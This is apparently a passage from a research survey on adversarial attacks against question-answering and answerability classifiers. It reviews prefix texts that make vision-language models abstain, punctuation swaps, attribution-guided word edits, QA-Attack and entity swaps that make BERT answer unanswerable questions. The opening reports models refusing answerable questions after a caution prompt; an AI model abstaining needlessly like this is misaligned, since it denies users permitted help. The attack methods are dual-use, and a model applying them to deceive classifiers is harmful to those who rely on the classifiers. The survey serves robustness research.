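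The closest modern relative of Halbe's prefix attack is an experiment by Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*. They put a fixed text in front of ordinary image questions. It describes the model as safe and cautious, tells it to answer only when the evidence is clearly visible, and supplies a sentence to use otherwise. On 2,000 questions from VQA v2, Qwen3-VL-8B abstained on none without the text and on 32% with it. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether particular objects are in a picture, it went from none to 56%. LLaVA-1.6 went from none to 13% and 4% on the same two datasets. (The paper's table labels its values as percentages, but 0.32% of 2,000 questions would be about six, too few for the analyses that follow, so they are evidently fractions.)

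Even when the models abstained, replacing the image with a blurred copy changed their internal scores for their first word, so they were still using the image. When Gupta and Chakraborty suppressed the activations linked to refusal, the models began to answer again. They describe many of the abandoned questions as being about clearly identifiable objects, for which abstaining is an oversensitive response. But the added text is an explicit request for caution, and a model that becomes more cautious is partly following that request. The experiment has no control text of the same length with a different request, so it cannot show how much of the effect comes from the text's meaning.

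## Swapping punctuation in a passage to make a question look unanswerable

The attacks on image and table models added words to the question. San Joaquin and Skubacz instead edited the passage, and they targeted a text classifier that outputs only "answerable" or "unanswerable", so any label the attack flips is an error about answerability. The attack is a small part of a University of Copenhagen course project, and they present its result as a plot, without numbers.

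### A dataset in which every question appears twice

The data come from *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020). Annotators working in 11 languages read the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question that interested them but that the excerpt did not answer. A Google search then supplied a Wikipedia article for each question, and annotators marked the paragraph that answered it or recorded that none did. Clark and colleagues also made a simpler version that keeps only the answering paragraph and drops the unanswerable questions.

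San Joaquin and Skubacz used Answerable TyDiQA, which adds unanswerable examples to the simpler version. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "answerable-tydiqa"* lists 116,067 training and 13,325 validation examples, each with a question and one Wikipedia paragraph. It does not give the source of the paragraphs without answers. San Joaquin and Skubacz kept 8,379 English, 15,387 Finnish and 9,814 Japanese examples, about half of them answerable in each language.

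Lavrinovics, Abdumalikov and Clausen used the same dataset and languages in *Project Report*, which they wrote for a Copenhagen course. They note that each question appears twice, once with a paragraph that answers it and once with a paragraph that does not. A classifier that sees only the question is therefore right exactly half the time, so any cue in this version of the dataset must involve the paragraph. On the original TyDi QA, the question-only classifier that Asai and Choi trained did better than guessing.

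The best Finnish word-count model in the Lavrinovics report used only the paragraph, not the question, and its accuracy was 74.7%. The BERT classifiers of San Joaquin and Skubacz used both texts and reached at most about 80%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a classifier can approach 80% accuracy on this dataset without checking whether the paragraph answers the question.

### The attack

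San Joaquin and Skubacz had limited computing resources, so they computed Integrated Gradients attributions for only five randomly chosen examples of each class. In many of the answerable examples, the period and comma were among the features that contributed most to the prediction "answerable". For "unanswerable", the corresponding features were the question mark and dash.

They then took the answerable examples that the classifier had labeled correctly, replaced every period with a question mark and every comma with a dash, and ran the classifier again. For example, "running, jumping, throwing, and walking." in one paragraph from the dataset would become "running- jumping- throwing- and walking?". The classifier's confidence in the correct label fell for many examples. For some it fell below 0.5, which changed the label to "unanswerable".

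If a classifier is used as a filter, making answerable questions look unanswerable does more harm than the reverse, because each flipped prediction removes an answerable question. Swapping punctuation also has a technical advantage over adding phrases because it replaces one character with another, so the text stays the same length and every word keeps its position.

### Missing numbers and controls

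San Joaquin and Skubacz do not report how many labels flipped. They attacked only examples that the classifier had got right, all of which started with confidence above 0.5, so labels could flip only from right to wrong. Any edit can push some of these examples below 0.5. If an edit is equally likely to raise or lower the confidence by 0.1, an example that starts at 0.55 will flip half the time. A classifier with 80% accuracy probably has many such borderline cases.

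San Joaquin and Skubacz did not try replacing the same number of low-attribution tokens in each passage, which would be the counterpart of a control phrase. They also did not try the reverse attack, editing unanswerable examples to look answerable.

Five examples per class is also a very small sample for choosing the characters. Even if the period had ranked near the top in all five answerable examples, it could do so in as few as 55% of answerable examples overall (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Periods and commas also occur in nearly every paragraph, so they have more chances to appear on such a list than any particular noun does.

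San Joaquin and Skubacz do not restate which language they attacked. It was most likely Finnish, because their error analysis just before the attack used the Finnish validation data. Japanese is unlikely because it has its own full stop and comma, which the swap they describe would not change.

The swap may also change a passage's content. An English paragraph in the dataset gives the thickness of the cortex as "2.3–2.8mm", and the swap turns "2.3" into "2?3". Finnish uses a decimal comma, so "3,5" (three and a half) becomes "3-5", which looks like a range. More generally, a sentence that ends in a question mark no longer clearly asserts anything. "The treaty was signed in 1937?" is weaker evidence for the date than the same words with a period, so a classifier is arguably correct to lower its confidence a little.

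Language models do pick up this difference. *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026) reports the opposite swap, replacing question marks and exclamation marks with periods, and finds that models trained to recognise sentence types relied heavily on the punctuation. San Joaquin and Skubacz did not ask people whether the edited passages still answered the questions. Most readers would probably say yes, but this attack needs that check more than a phrase like "in not many words" does.

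The result is still good evidence that changing punctuation can flip this classifier's label. It does not establish that using attributions to choose the edit works better than choosing one at random, or that the classifier learned to rely on periods and commas themselves.

### Why punctuation might predict the label

None of the reports discussed here gives counts of punctuation marks by label for this dataset, so the following explanations are conjecture, though some have indirect support.

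One possible reason periods predict the label is that longer paragraphs are more likely to contain the answer. Suppose an article has one paragraph of eight sentences and another of two, and the answer is equally likely to be in any of the ten sentences. The longer paragraph then contains the answer 80% of the time. If the paragraph without the answer serves as the unanswerable example, answerable paragraphs average 6.8 sentences and unanswerable ones 3.2, so counting periods would help predict the label. Paragraphs within an article can differ this much in length. In one Indonesian article from the original dataset, displayed on Hugging Face, they range from about 160 to 2,000 bytes. But this explanation assumes that both paragraphs come from the same article, which the dataset card does not confirm.

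The evidence on length is mixed. Lavrinovics and colleagues found that their English and Japanese word-weight models tended to label short inputs unanswerable, but the Finnish model's errors were unrelated to length. They also flipped the prediction for an English example by cutting its last 11 tokens, although the answer remained. The deleted text included a period, but also a number and the word "CSS", the subject of the question. Escudero González, Branas Soria and Turner (2023), in *NLP Project*, tested a rule on Arabic, Bengali and Indonesian data that appear to come from the same dataset. The rule labeled a paragraph answerable if it was longer than the average answering paragraph or had enough common words. Its accuracy was only 53% to 61%, so length is probably a weak cue by itself.

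Another possible explanation is that Finnish puts a period after the day in a date, so "6 August" is "6. elokuuta". In one Finnish example from Lavrinovics and colleagues, the question is when the writer Charles Fort was born, and three of the four periods in the one-sentence paragraph belong to dates. San Joaquin and Skubacz found that "born" was the most common last word in the Finnish questions and that "when" was among the most common first words. A period may therefore raise the probability of "answerable" because it often comes with a date. That would be a reasonable, if crude, use of evidence, and the swap would have damaged the dates.

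The position of the answer could strengthen this effect. Clark and colleagues tested a baseline that always picks an article's first passage. It found the answer for 47% of the answerable Finnish questions, although Finnish articles have 35 candidate passages on average. Opening paragraphs of biographies usually give dates of birth and death. If the unanswerable paragraphs come from later in articles, a classifier can do well by recognising opening paragraphs.

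Lavrinovics and colleagues' English word-weight model also gave the question mark a large negative weight, towards "unanswerable". This is more puzzling, because every question occurs with both labels, so its own question mark carries no information. Length may explain this too. By default, the software they used scales the word weights of each input so that their squares add up to 1. In an input with 25 different, equally weighted tokens, each gets 0.2, while in an input with 100, each gets 0.1. The question mark counts for more when the paragraph is short, so a negative weight on it pushes short paragraphs towards "unanswerable". It is unknown whether anything similar happens in the BERT classifier.

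Formatting might explain the dash. Clark and colleagues removed tables, long lists and information boxes from the articles, but they allowed other paragraph-like elements of a web page as passages. Leftover short lists or captions would tend to have dashes and no final period, and would seldom answer a question.

A classifier can do fairly well on such data without punctuation. Escudero González and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words, then trained a recurrent network that reached 67% on Indonesian and 74% on Arabic and Bengali. The BERT classifier may use punctuation because it is available, even though other features carry much of the same information.

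### Periods as summaries of sentences

Punctuation marks, like words, have vectors that reflect their context. Recent work on language models suggests that the period's vector may hold a summary of the whole sentence that later computation relies on. Changing the period might then interfere with how the model processes the passage, whether or not periods correlate with answerability.

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the preceding text a trained decoder could reconstruct from a single token's vectors. The decoder did best with punctuation marks and determiners such as "the", and worst with nouns. Removing all punctuation from the input lowered the accuracy of four small language models by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, where the relevant facts are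 scattered through long distracting text. These losses are modest, and BABILong's distracting text makes the task somewhat like finding an answer in a passage.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) report the experiment closest to answerability in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*. They trained three models to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules with "True", "False" or "Unknown", where "Unknown" amounts to "unanswerable". Then, one layer at a time, they zeroed either the vectors of periods and question marks or all the other vectors. In five of the twelve layers of GPT-2, a model from 2019, accuracy collapsed without the punctuation vectors and stayed high with only those vectors. The same was true of only one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and of none in Gemma.

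Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the vector of the first period with the one from a different prompt, then asked about a fact from that other prompt. Making this swap at the fourth layer led the DeepSeek model to answer according to the other prompt's fact about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at other layers. The swap had little effect on Gemma. The role of periods therefore varies a lot between models, and BERT, which reads text in both directions, may not use them as GPT-2 does.

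Work from 2026 still treats periods as places where information collects. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) analyses the period's vector as an encoding of the whole preceding sentence or list. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) describes a method that learns how to combine a prompt's token vectors into one. The method usually gave the highest weight to meaningful words such as names, but in 10% of cases it gave the highest weight to the final punctuation mark. But a question mark in the same place could collect the same information, so swapping the character may alter that information only slightly, whereas setting the punctuation mark's vector to zero removes it.

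The choice of character can still matter for other reasons. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) compared 30 characters as separators between the worked examples in a prompt. In one set of results, accuracy was 65.0% with a question mark and at least 79% with every other character. In another, the question mark gave the lowest accuracy, 35.0%, compared with 74.9% for an exclamation mark. In a third, the question mark was among the best, at 82.5%. The results suggest that the effect of a question mark depends on the model and the task, although these separators are not part of a passage. None of these studies repeats San Joaquin and Skubacz's punctuation swap on a current model.

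### An experiment that would make the result firm

In a better test, the researchers would first compute attributions for several hundred examples of each class in each language and compare punctuation marks with other tokens that occur about as often. They would then edit a separate set of answerable examples. With 500 examples, a flip rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

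The original attack removed periods and commas and added question marks and dashes all at once, so separating these effects would require several versions of each passage. One version would change only the periods to question marks, and another would change them to semicolons. A third would keep the punctuation and replace the same number of low-attribution tokens. If semicolons caused as many errors as question marks, and the replaced tokens caused few, the loss of the period would be the likely cause. If only question marks caused errors, the classifier would be responding to the question mark itself or to the change from statements to questions. All versions should leave dates and decimals intact, and people should confirm that the passages still answer the questions.

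The reverse attack needs some adaptation. Few Wikipedia paragraphs contain question marks, so changing them to periods would mostly affect the one at the end of the question. More passages contain dashes, which could be replaced with commas. An attacker could also split long sentences in unanswerable passages to add periods without adding facts.

Finally, the researchers could retrain the classifier on pairs in which both paragraphs for a question have the same number of sentences and dates. If the swap then flipped far fewer labels, the classifier had probably learned to use punctuation as a proxy for length or dates. If it flipped as many as before, the cause would more likely be how BERT represents the edited text.

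## Comparing methods for choosing which words to change

Mudrakarta and colleagues, Halbe, and San Joaquin and Skubacz used attributions to choose their edits. Other researchers have ranked words by different methods, and some have compared their rankings with a random order. Ranking often helps the attacker less than one might expect.

### What each ranking measures and costs

The most direct method is to delete a word, run the model again and see how far the probability of its original prediction falls. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define the importance of word *i* as

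$$g(x_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the original prediction $y$, and $x_{-i}$ is the input without word $i$. The attacker needs only the model's output probabilities but must run the model once on the full input and once for each word removed, so a 150-word passage takes 151 runs.

Using gradients takes less computation than deleting each word in turn, but it requires access to the model's parameters. Feng and colleagues take the dot product of each word's vector and the gradient of the output with respect to that vector. This estimates the effect of every deletion from one forward and one backward pass, and in their experiments it selected the same words as trying all the deletions. Integrated Gradients repeats the gradient computation at many points.

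An attention layer gives each token a new vector, a weighted average of the vectors of other tokens. The attention weights measure how much each one contributed. The model computes these weights whenever it runs, so an attacker with access to its internals can read them after one run. But even BERT has more than a hundred sets of weights, and the attacker has to decide how to combine them.

The rankings can disagree, as in this constructed example. Suppose a model answers "When was Fort born?" with a date. Its confidence is 0.7 if the question contains "when" or "born" or both, plus 0.2 if it contains "Fort". The table gives its attention weights.

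| Word | Attention | Removal | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 0.10 | 0 | 0.35 |
| was | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Fort | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| born | 0.10 | 0 | 0.35 |

Deleting "when" or "born" alone does not change the classifier's output, because the other word is enough, so removal ranks "Fort" first. Integrated Gradients adds all the words gradually to an empty question and divides the 0.7 equally between "when" and "born". Attention ranks "was" first, although the later layers do not use its contribution. An attacker who can delete only one word should follow the removal ranking. If the attacker can delete two, the best choice is "when" and "born", which removal ranks joint last.

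Attention and the other rankings also disagree in real models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For a recurrent network that answered questions about CNN articles, tau was 0.20 between attention and gradients and 0.16 between attention and removal. A tau of 0.20 means that two rankings put about 60% of word pairs in the same order. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one example, reproduced in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), the question is "Where is Sandra?", and moving the attention to the place where John had gone hardly affected the output.

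Serrano and Smith (2019) concluded in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that attention "noisily predicts" importance and that gradients often predict it better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation in every case, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recounts. Most of this debate concerned small recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so the findings may not apply to BERT or its successors.

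### Ranked order against random order

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (*Searching for a Search Method*, 2020) directly tested how much ranking the words helps an attacker. They attacked BERT classifiers for sentiment (Yelp and movie reviews) and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). Entailment resembles answerability because both labels depend on how two texts relate. The attacker goes through the words in a given order, replaces each with the substitute that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and stops when the predicted label changes. The table shows success rates with substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings.

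| Order of words | Yelp | Movie reviews | Entailment | Share of words changed (Yelp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by removal | 91.9% | 53.6% | 84.8% | 5.10% |
| by gradient | 77.6% | 56.6% | 68.4% | 5.58% |
| random | 72.3% | 48.8% | 82.6% | 7.46% |

Ranking words by removal beat random order by 20 points on the long Yelp reviews but by only 2 on entailment, where random order also beat ranking by gradients by 14. With two other sources of substitutes, random order was never more than four points behind removal. Random order does well because the attacker still tries every substitute for each word and keeps the one that most harms the classifier's prediction. The more dependable benefit of ranking by removal, at least on Yelp, is that the attacker changes fewer words.

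For large language models, computing gradients can take more memory than the attacker has. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, therefore ranked the words of Polish texts by their effect on a small classifier. They measured this effect with SHAP, which hides many sets of words and divides the change in output among the words. They then introduced typing errors and similar changes into the top-ranked words and gave the texts to larger models. The most effective type of error reversed 49% of the correct answers that Bielik, a Polish model, gave on cyberbullying detection, and 37% of Mistral 7B's. They tested changes to randomly chosen words only on the small classifiers, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributed to these figures. They also left punctuation out of the ranking, so their method could not have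 found the cue that San Joaquin and Skubacz attacked.

### QA-Attack

QA-Attack chooses which words to change by combining attention scores with the effect of deleting each word. Li, Ni and colleagues proposed it in *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (2024), and Li and colleagues published a longer journal version in 2025. The attack edits only the passage. It first scores each passage word by averaging the attention weights of T5, a model that reads a text and generates another. It then deletes each word in turn and measures how much the log-probability of the original answer falls. It puts both sets of scores on the same scale, adds them, and selects the five words with the highest totals. Finally, it masks these words, uses BERT to predict two likely replacements for each, and keeps the version that moves the output furthest from the original answer.

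Li and colleagues attacked T5, LongT5 (a variant for long texts) and BERT-base. For yes/no questions, they used BoolQ, a set of about 16,000 Google queries with passages. An attack on BoolQ succeeds when it flips the label, as with an answerability classifier. The table gives the models' scores after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Victim | F1 before | F1 after QA-Attack | F1 after six rival attacks | Exact match after QA-Attack | Exact match after rivals |
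|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 85.2 | 8.64 | 11.23–20.11 | 13.9 | 14.74–19.36 |
| BERT-base | 80.4 | 18.39 | 20.13–33.02 | 6.51 | 8.93–13.28 |
| LongT5 | 86.1 | 17.67 | 20.23–33.02 | 7.03 | 7.44–11.57 |

Li and colleagues report no success rates, but one can estimate them by assuming that the attack never turned a wrong answer into a right one. By exact match, the attack flipped about 84% of T5's correct answers and 92% of the other two models' correct answers. By F1, the estimates are 90% for T5 and 77% to 79% for the others. Under attack, all three models do far worse than guessing because the attacker checks each edit and keeps one that flips the answer.

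Exact match and F1 should be equal when the answer is one word, because F1 for word overlap is also 100 if the word is right and 0 if it is wrong. F1 here may be a different score, computed from the "yes" and "no" classes, but that would not explain SQuAD 1.1, where exact match after the attack is also higher than F1 (13.31 against 6.42 for BERT). Average F1 cannot be lower than exact match, because every exact match has an F1 of 100.

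The tables contain other signs of error. Two of the rival attacks have identical results on BERT-base and LongT5 in every column, and a later table gives T5's F1 on BoolQ as 15.16 instead of 8.64 under the same settings. The attack probably flips most answers, but its small margins over its rivals are not reliable.

Li and colleagues also attacked T5 on yes/no questions, reducing its F1 score to 8.91 on medical records (EMRQA) and 8.63 on financial reports (FinQA). Rival attacks reduced it to between 9.36 and 12.14.

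Among the datasets of informative questions, which ask for a name, place or other detail, SQuAD 2.0 matters most here because it includes unanswerable questions. The attack cut T5's F1 on it from 81.3 to 9.13. About half of the validation questions are unanswerable, so if these scores are right and cover the whole validation set, T5 correctly abstained on more than three fifths of the unanswerable questions before the attack and less than a fifth after it. In that case, the edits made T5 answer many questions that it had rightly declined, but Li and colleagues do not report results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately. On the other informative datasets (SQuAD 1.1, NarrativeQA and NewsQA), F1 after the attack was between 3.6 and 15.3.

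In the ablations, the combined ranking did more damage than attention or removal alone, however many words were changed. Giving attention more weight in the sum weakened the attack slightly, while giving removal more weight weakened it considerably, so attention seems to have been more useful. This is surprising given Jain and Wallace's results. One possible reason is that T5's attention picks out passage words related to the question, and changing those words is more likely to change the evidence. Li and colleagues did not test a random-word baseline, which Yoo and colleagues had found hard to beat.

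The source of the replacements made a large difference. T5's exact match on BoolQ was 29.08 with replacements from HowNet, 21.63 with WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms, and 13.9 with BERT's suggestions. BERT suggests any word that fits the gap, such as "April" for "March" in "the treaty was signed in March", although Li and colleagues call its suggestions synonyms. Some of BERT's advantage may therefore come from edits that change the meaning.

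Both worked examples in the preprint have five replacements. In the first, the question is whether the film *The Strangers* was based on a true story. Changing "inspired by real-life events" to "influenced by real-life incidents", along with three smaller changes, switches the model's answer from "yes" to "no". A human reader would be unlikely to change the answer, so the model was oversensitive. In the second, the question is who ruled the Duchy of Normandy. The edit changes "Richard I of Normandy" to "William I of Normandy", and the model answers "William I of Normandy", which is a reasonable reading of the new passage.

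QA-Attack's checks on meaning would not catch edits that change the correct answer. On SQuAD 1.1, the attack changed 7.24% of the tokens and introduced few grammatical errors, and the edited passages shared most of their words with the originals. Replacing one ruler's name with another's also changes few words and breaks no grammar rule. The table meant to show how similar the passages are in meaning repeats the similarity scores for the answers. No people judged the edits, and Li and colleagues say that human perception was not their focus. They explain the attack's success on yes/no questions by noting that changing "always" to "sometimes" can invert the correct answer, in which case a model is right to change its answer. About 43% of the words that QA-Attack replaced on BoolQ were adjectives or adverbs, so many of the changed answers could be correct for this reason.

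### Input reduction

Input reduction starts from the bottom of the ranking. Feng and colleagues repeatedly delete the least important word of a question, recompute the scores, and stop when any further deletion would change the prediction. They keep several candidates at each step to find shorter questions. The words that remain should be those the prediction depends on.

They applied this to DrQA, a recurrent reading model from 2017 that they trained on the original SQuAD. The model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with confidence 0.78, and it gave the same answer with confidence 0.91 when the question was reduced to the word "did". Reduction shortened questions to 2.27 words on average. People who read the passages scored 80.6 F1 with the full questions and 31.7 with the reduced ones. They preferred the reduced questions to random fragments of the same length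 only 54% of the time.

A word can get a low importance score even when the question depends on it, which can reveal a fault in the model. For "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the lowest-ranked word was "Broncos". The passage says where both teams practiced, so the question has no definite answer without the name, but the model kept the same answer and confidence when the name was removed. The ranking accurately showed that the model did not rely on the word.

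The scores can also change abruptly after a harmless edit. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one deletion elsewhere. In the constructed example above, deleting "when" instead raises the removal score of "born" from 0 to 0.7. An attacker changing several words should therefore recompute the ranking after each change, which multiplies the computation required.

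Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since nothing in training teaches the model to assign low confidence to nonsense. They trained it further to spread its probability over many answers when given a fragment. The average reduced question then grew to 4.97 words. For example, a question previously reduced to "did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?". Accuracy on normal questions did not fall.

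Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, doubt this explanation. BERT is usually better calibrated than older models, but its SQuAD questions still shrank from 11.5 tokens to 2.3. It was more confident about the fragment than about the full question in 85% of cases. The fragments also worked on models trained on other datasets, closing 47% of the gap between random fragments and full questions. They therefore seem to carry useful information, even if people cannot see it. Training against overconfidence did not help much either, as F1 on unfamiliar datasets fell by 2.7 points on average.

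In 40% of the SQuAD cases, reduction deleted the whole question and the answer stayed the same. The passage alone was enough in those cases, so no ranking of question words could explain the prediction. Neither study used models that could abstain, so a confidence of 0.91 for "did" means that the model scored one span above all others in the passage. It does not measure whether the question is answerable.

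### Predicting which examples survive an attack

If attributions show what a model relies on, they should help predict how it will behave when the input changes. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) tested this on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*. They took 276 SQuAD examples for which Jia and Liang's inserted-sentence attack had at least four valid versions, and used attributions to predict whether the model's answer would stay the same under all of them.

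Their predictor uses only the attributions for the original example. It adds up the importance of the proper nouns and numbers in the question, such as "Florida" and "50" in a question about a stadium for Super Bowl 50. If the total is above a threshold, it predicts that the model will withstand the attack, on the theory that a sentence about something else will not mislead a model that relies on these words.

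| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| always the more common outcome | 52.1% | – |
| model's confidence | 58.3% | 0.578 |
| DiffMask (learns which words it can hide) | 57.6% | 0.536 |
| Archipelago (interactions between words) | 58.6% | 0.562 |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.6% | 0.611 |
| SHAP | 65.9% | 0.683 |
| LIME (hides words, fits a linear model) | 67.7% | 0.683 |
| attention attribution | 69.4% | 0.725 |
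| attention attribution, layer by layer | 70.0% | 0.721 |

Integrated Gradients beat the model's own confidence by 3.3 percentage points, or about nine examples. The best methods gained almost 12 points, but were still wrong about three examples in ten. They apply the idea of Integrated Gradients to the attention weights and so score pairs of words, which suits a task that depends on how the question and passage relate.

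The accuracies are also somewhat optimistic, because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best result on the same examples they used to measure accuracy. A second experiment, on 50 yes/no comparison questions, shows how much this can matter in a small sample. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing, but still reached 64% accuracy, compared with 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. Integrated Gradients reached 72% accuracy (AUROC 0.752), and the layer-by-layer method reached 84% (AUROC 0.879).

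One of these questions asked whether two films were both documentaries. The model correctly answered yes, but it still answered yes when Ye and colleagues replaced one or both instances of "documentary" in the film descriptions with "romance". Integrated Gradients had given both instances high scores, so an attacker who trusted the attributions would have chosen an edit that did not change the answer.

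### What a high attribution establishes

A high Integrated Gradients score means that a word received a large share of the change in output from the baseline, but changing that word may not change the prediction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general form of this limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, whose attributions must add up to the total change in output. Without further assumptions about the model, these attributions are not guaranteed to predict how the output responds to a change in a feature any better than random guessing.

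With a single feature, for example, the attribution has to equal the whole difference in output between the baseline and the real input, whatever happens in between. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline and 0.6 at the real input. In one model it rises steadily to 0.6, while in another it rises to 0.8 and is falling when it reaches 0.6. The attribution is 0.6 in both, but increasing the feature slightly from its real value raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second.

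This is a worst-case result, and Ye and colleagues' scores show that attributions can still be informative about a particular model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on the changes of interest, as an attacker does when testing candidate edits.

A high removal score shows that deleting the word lowers the model's confidence, but the attacker may want to replace the word instead. Deletion can also leave ungrammatical text unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes training on the same kind of altered input a condition for trusting an attribution. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that, for models that write their answers, it also matters which output the attribution explains. If a model replies "The passage does not give a date", the words that best explain "not" may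 differ from those that explain "date".

The size of an attribution also cannot distinguish a surface cue from a legitimate reason. The word "never" may get a high score because the model has detected that the passage contradicts the question, or because most SQuAD 2.0 questions with "never" are unanswerable. Two edits can help distinguish these cases. One rewords the question without "never" but keeps its meaning, and the other keeps "never" but changes the passage so that it contains the answer. A model that relies on the cue will tend to wrongly switch to "answerable" after the first edit and wrongly stay with "unanswerable" after the second.

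## Changing a question so that it loses its answer but keeps the model's prediction

Most of the attacks described so far try to change a model's prediction without changing the correct answer. Welbl and colleagues instead edited questions so that the passage no longer answered them, then looked for cases in which the model still gave its old answer. A model that does this is undersensitive, meaning that it treats an unanswerable question as answerable.

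In Welbl and colleagues' main example, the passage says that Spanish settlers attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", a BERT Large model trained on SQuAD 2.0 answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98%. The researchers then replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", and the probability of "San Mateo" rose to 99%. The passage doesn't mention Oppenheimer, so the model should have abstained.

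### How the search works

The attack turns a question $x$ into an altered question $x'$. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's original answer, the attack succeeds when

$$P(\hat{y} \mid x') > P(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

The model must therefore give the same answer with a higher probability than before. A swap that lowered the probability from 98% to 97% would count as a failure, even though the model still gave the unsupported answer.

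Welbl and colleagues tried two kinds of substitution. A name swap replaces a named entity with another of the same type, such as one place with another. Software assigns the types and sometimes gets them wrong, which is presumably why one swap replaced a fort with a physicist. A part-of-speech swap replaces a word with another of the same grammatical class. One such swap changed "What percentage of Victorians are Christian?" to "What percentage of Victorians are Girlish?", and the model's probability for its original answer, "61.1%", rose from 0.92 to 0.93. The replacements came from the Wikipedia paragraphs in the SQuAD 2.0 training data, which supplied an average of 5,126 names per type and 2,337 words per grammatical class. The researchers left prepositions, determiners, question words and a few other classes unchanged, because swapping them often made little difference or produced a malformed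 question.

A single swap is often not enough, so the attack uses beam search. In each round, the search tries up to 256 randomly chosen replacements for each version of the question and keeps the five edited versions that give the old answer the highest probability. It repeats this for up to six rounds and stops as soon as one version meets the condition. The search therefore runs the model at most 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 times per question. The attacker needs only the model's output probabilities, not attributions.

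### What the success rates count

At the largest budget, name swaps succeeded on 54.7% of the questions attacked. Part-of-speech swaps succeeded on more than 60% with one round and 32 candidates, and up to 95% with a larger budget.

These are worst-case rates, because one success among thousands of attempts is enough. But they don't depend only on the number of attempts. If each name swap had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on every question, 960 attempts (the limit with 32 candidates per round) would succeed on about 62% of questions, and 7,680 would succeed on nearly all of them. The actual rate rose only from 44.0% to 54.7%, so evidently swaps succeed quite easily on some questions and almost never on others.

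The edits are automatic, so some of the new questions are nonsense or still have the old answer. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind:

| Judgement | Name swaps | Part-of-speech swaps |
|---|---|---|
| valid: different answer or none | 84% | 51% |
| same answer still correct | 5% | 15% |
| incoherent meaning | 5% | 24% |
| syntax error | 6% | 10% |

Multiplying the success rates by these shares gives valid name swaps for about 46% of questions (0.547 × 0.84) and valid part-of-speech swaps for about 48% (0.95 × 0.51). The 40-point advantage of part-of-speech swaps shrinks to 2 points, which is well within the sampling error. The 46% and 48% estimates are probably too low, because the search stopped at its first success. If that question was invalid, the search might have found a valid one by continuing, and Welbl and colleagues note that vulnerable questions often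 had several successful versions.

Two other features of the count make it a less direct measure of answerability errors. "Valid" includes questions to which the passage gives a different answer, and a model that keeps the old answer to one of these has chosen the wrong answer rather than misjudged whether the question is answerable. The attack also skipped only questions on which the model abstained, without requiring the original answer to be correct. The pool therefore seems to include unanswerable questions that the model had already wrongly answered, and for these the swap did not turn a correct judgement into a wrong one. The model answered 24% of the unanswerable test questions, and these would make up at least 19% of the pool.

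People may also disagree about what counts as a valid question. Welbl and colleagues accepted one that asks which city in Victoria is called the cricket ground of "the Delhi Metro Rail Corporation Limited". The model answered "Melbourne", and the probability it gave that answer rose from 0.63 to 0.75. A person might also say "Melbourne", assuming the questioner had made a mistake. *MultiHoax* (2025), a dataset of questions with false premises, criticises entity swaps for leaving it unclear whether a premise is false or merely impossible to verify. This matters less for an answerability classifier, since the passage doesn't answer the question in either case, but it affects what a helpful reply would include.

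More careful construction can reduce the problem. For *ELOQ*, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2024) had a language model list the claims in a news article, hid some of them and had the model guess what was missing. They discarded guesses that the article supported and turned the rest into questions. People checked 216 questions, about half of them meant to be answerable, and found that 94.9% had the right label. This figure is not directly comparable with the 84% for name swaps, because an attack search tends to select questions for which the model keeps its old answer, including some for which that answer is still correct.

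### Which questions are vulnerable

The model gave its original answers an average probability of 72.9% on vulnerable questions and 83.8% on questions that resisted the attack. Some of this difference arises because the attack succeeds only if it raises the probability, and a probability that starts near 100% has little room to rise.

The question word is more informative. "What" questions made up 56.4% of the resistant questions but only 42.1% of the vulnerable ones. Welbl and colleagues suggest that "where" or "who" indicates the type of answer more narrowly than "what" does, so the model can pick a place or person from the passage without using the rest of the question. The 2018 image model seemed to use generic words in a similar way.

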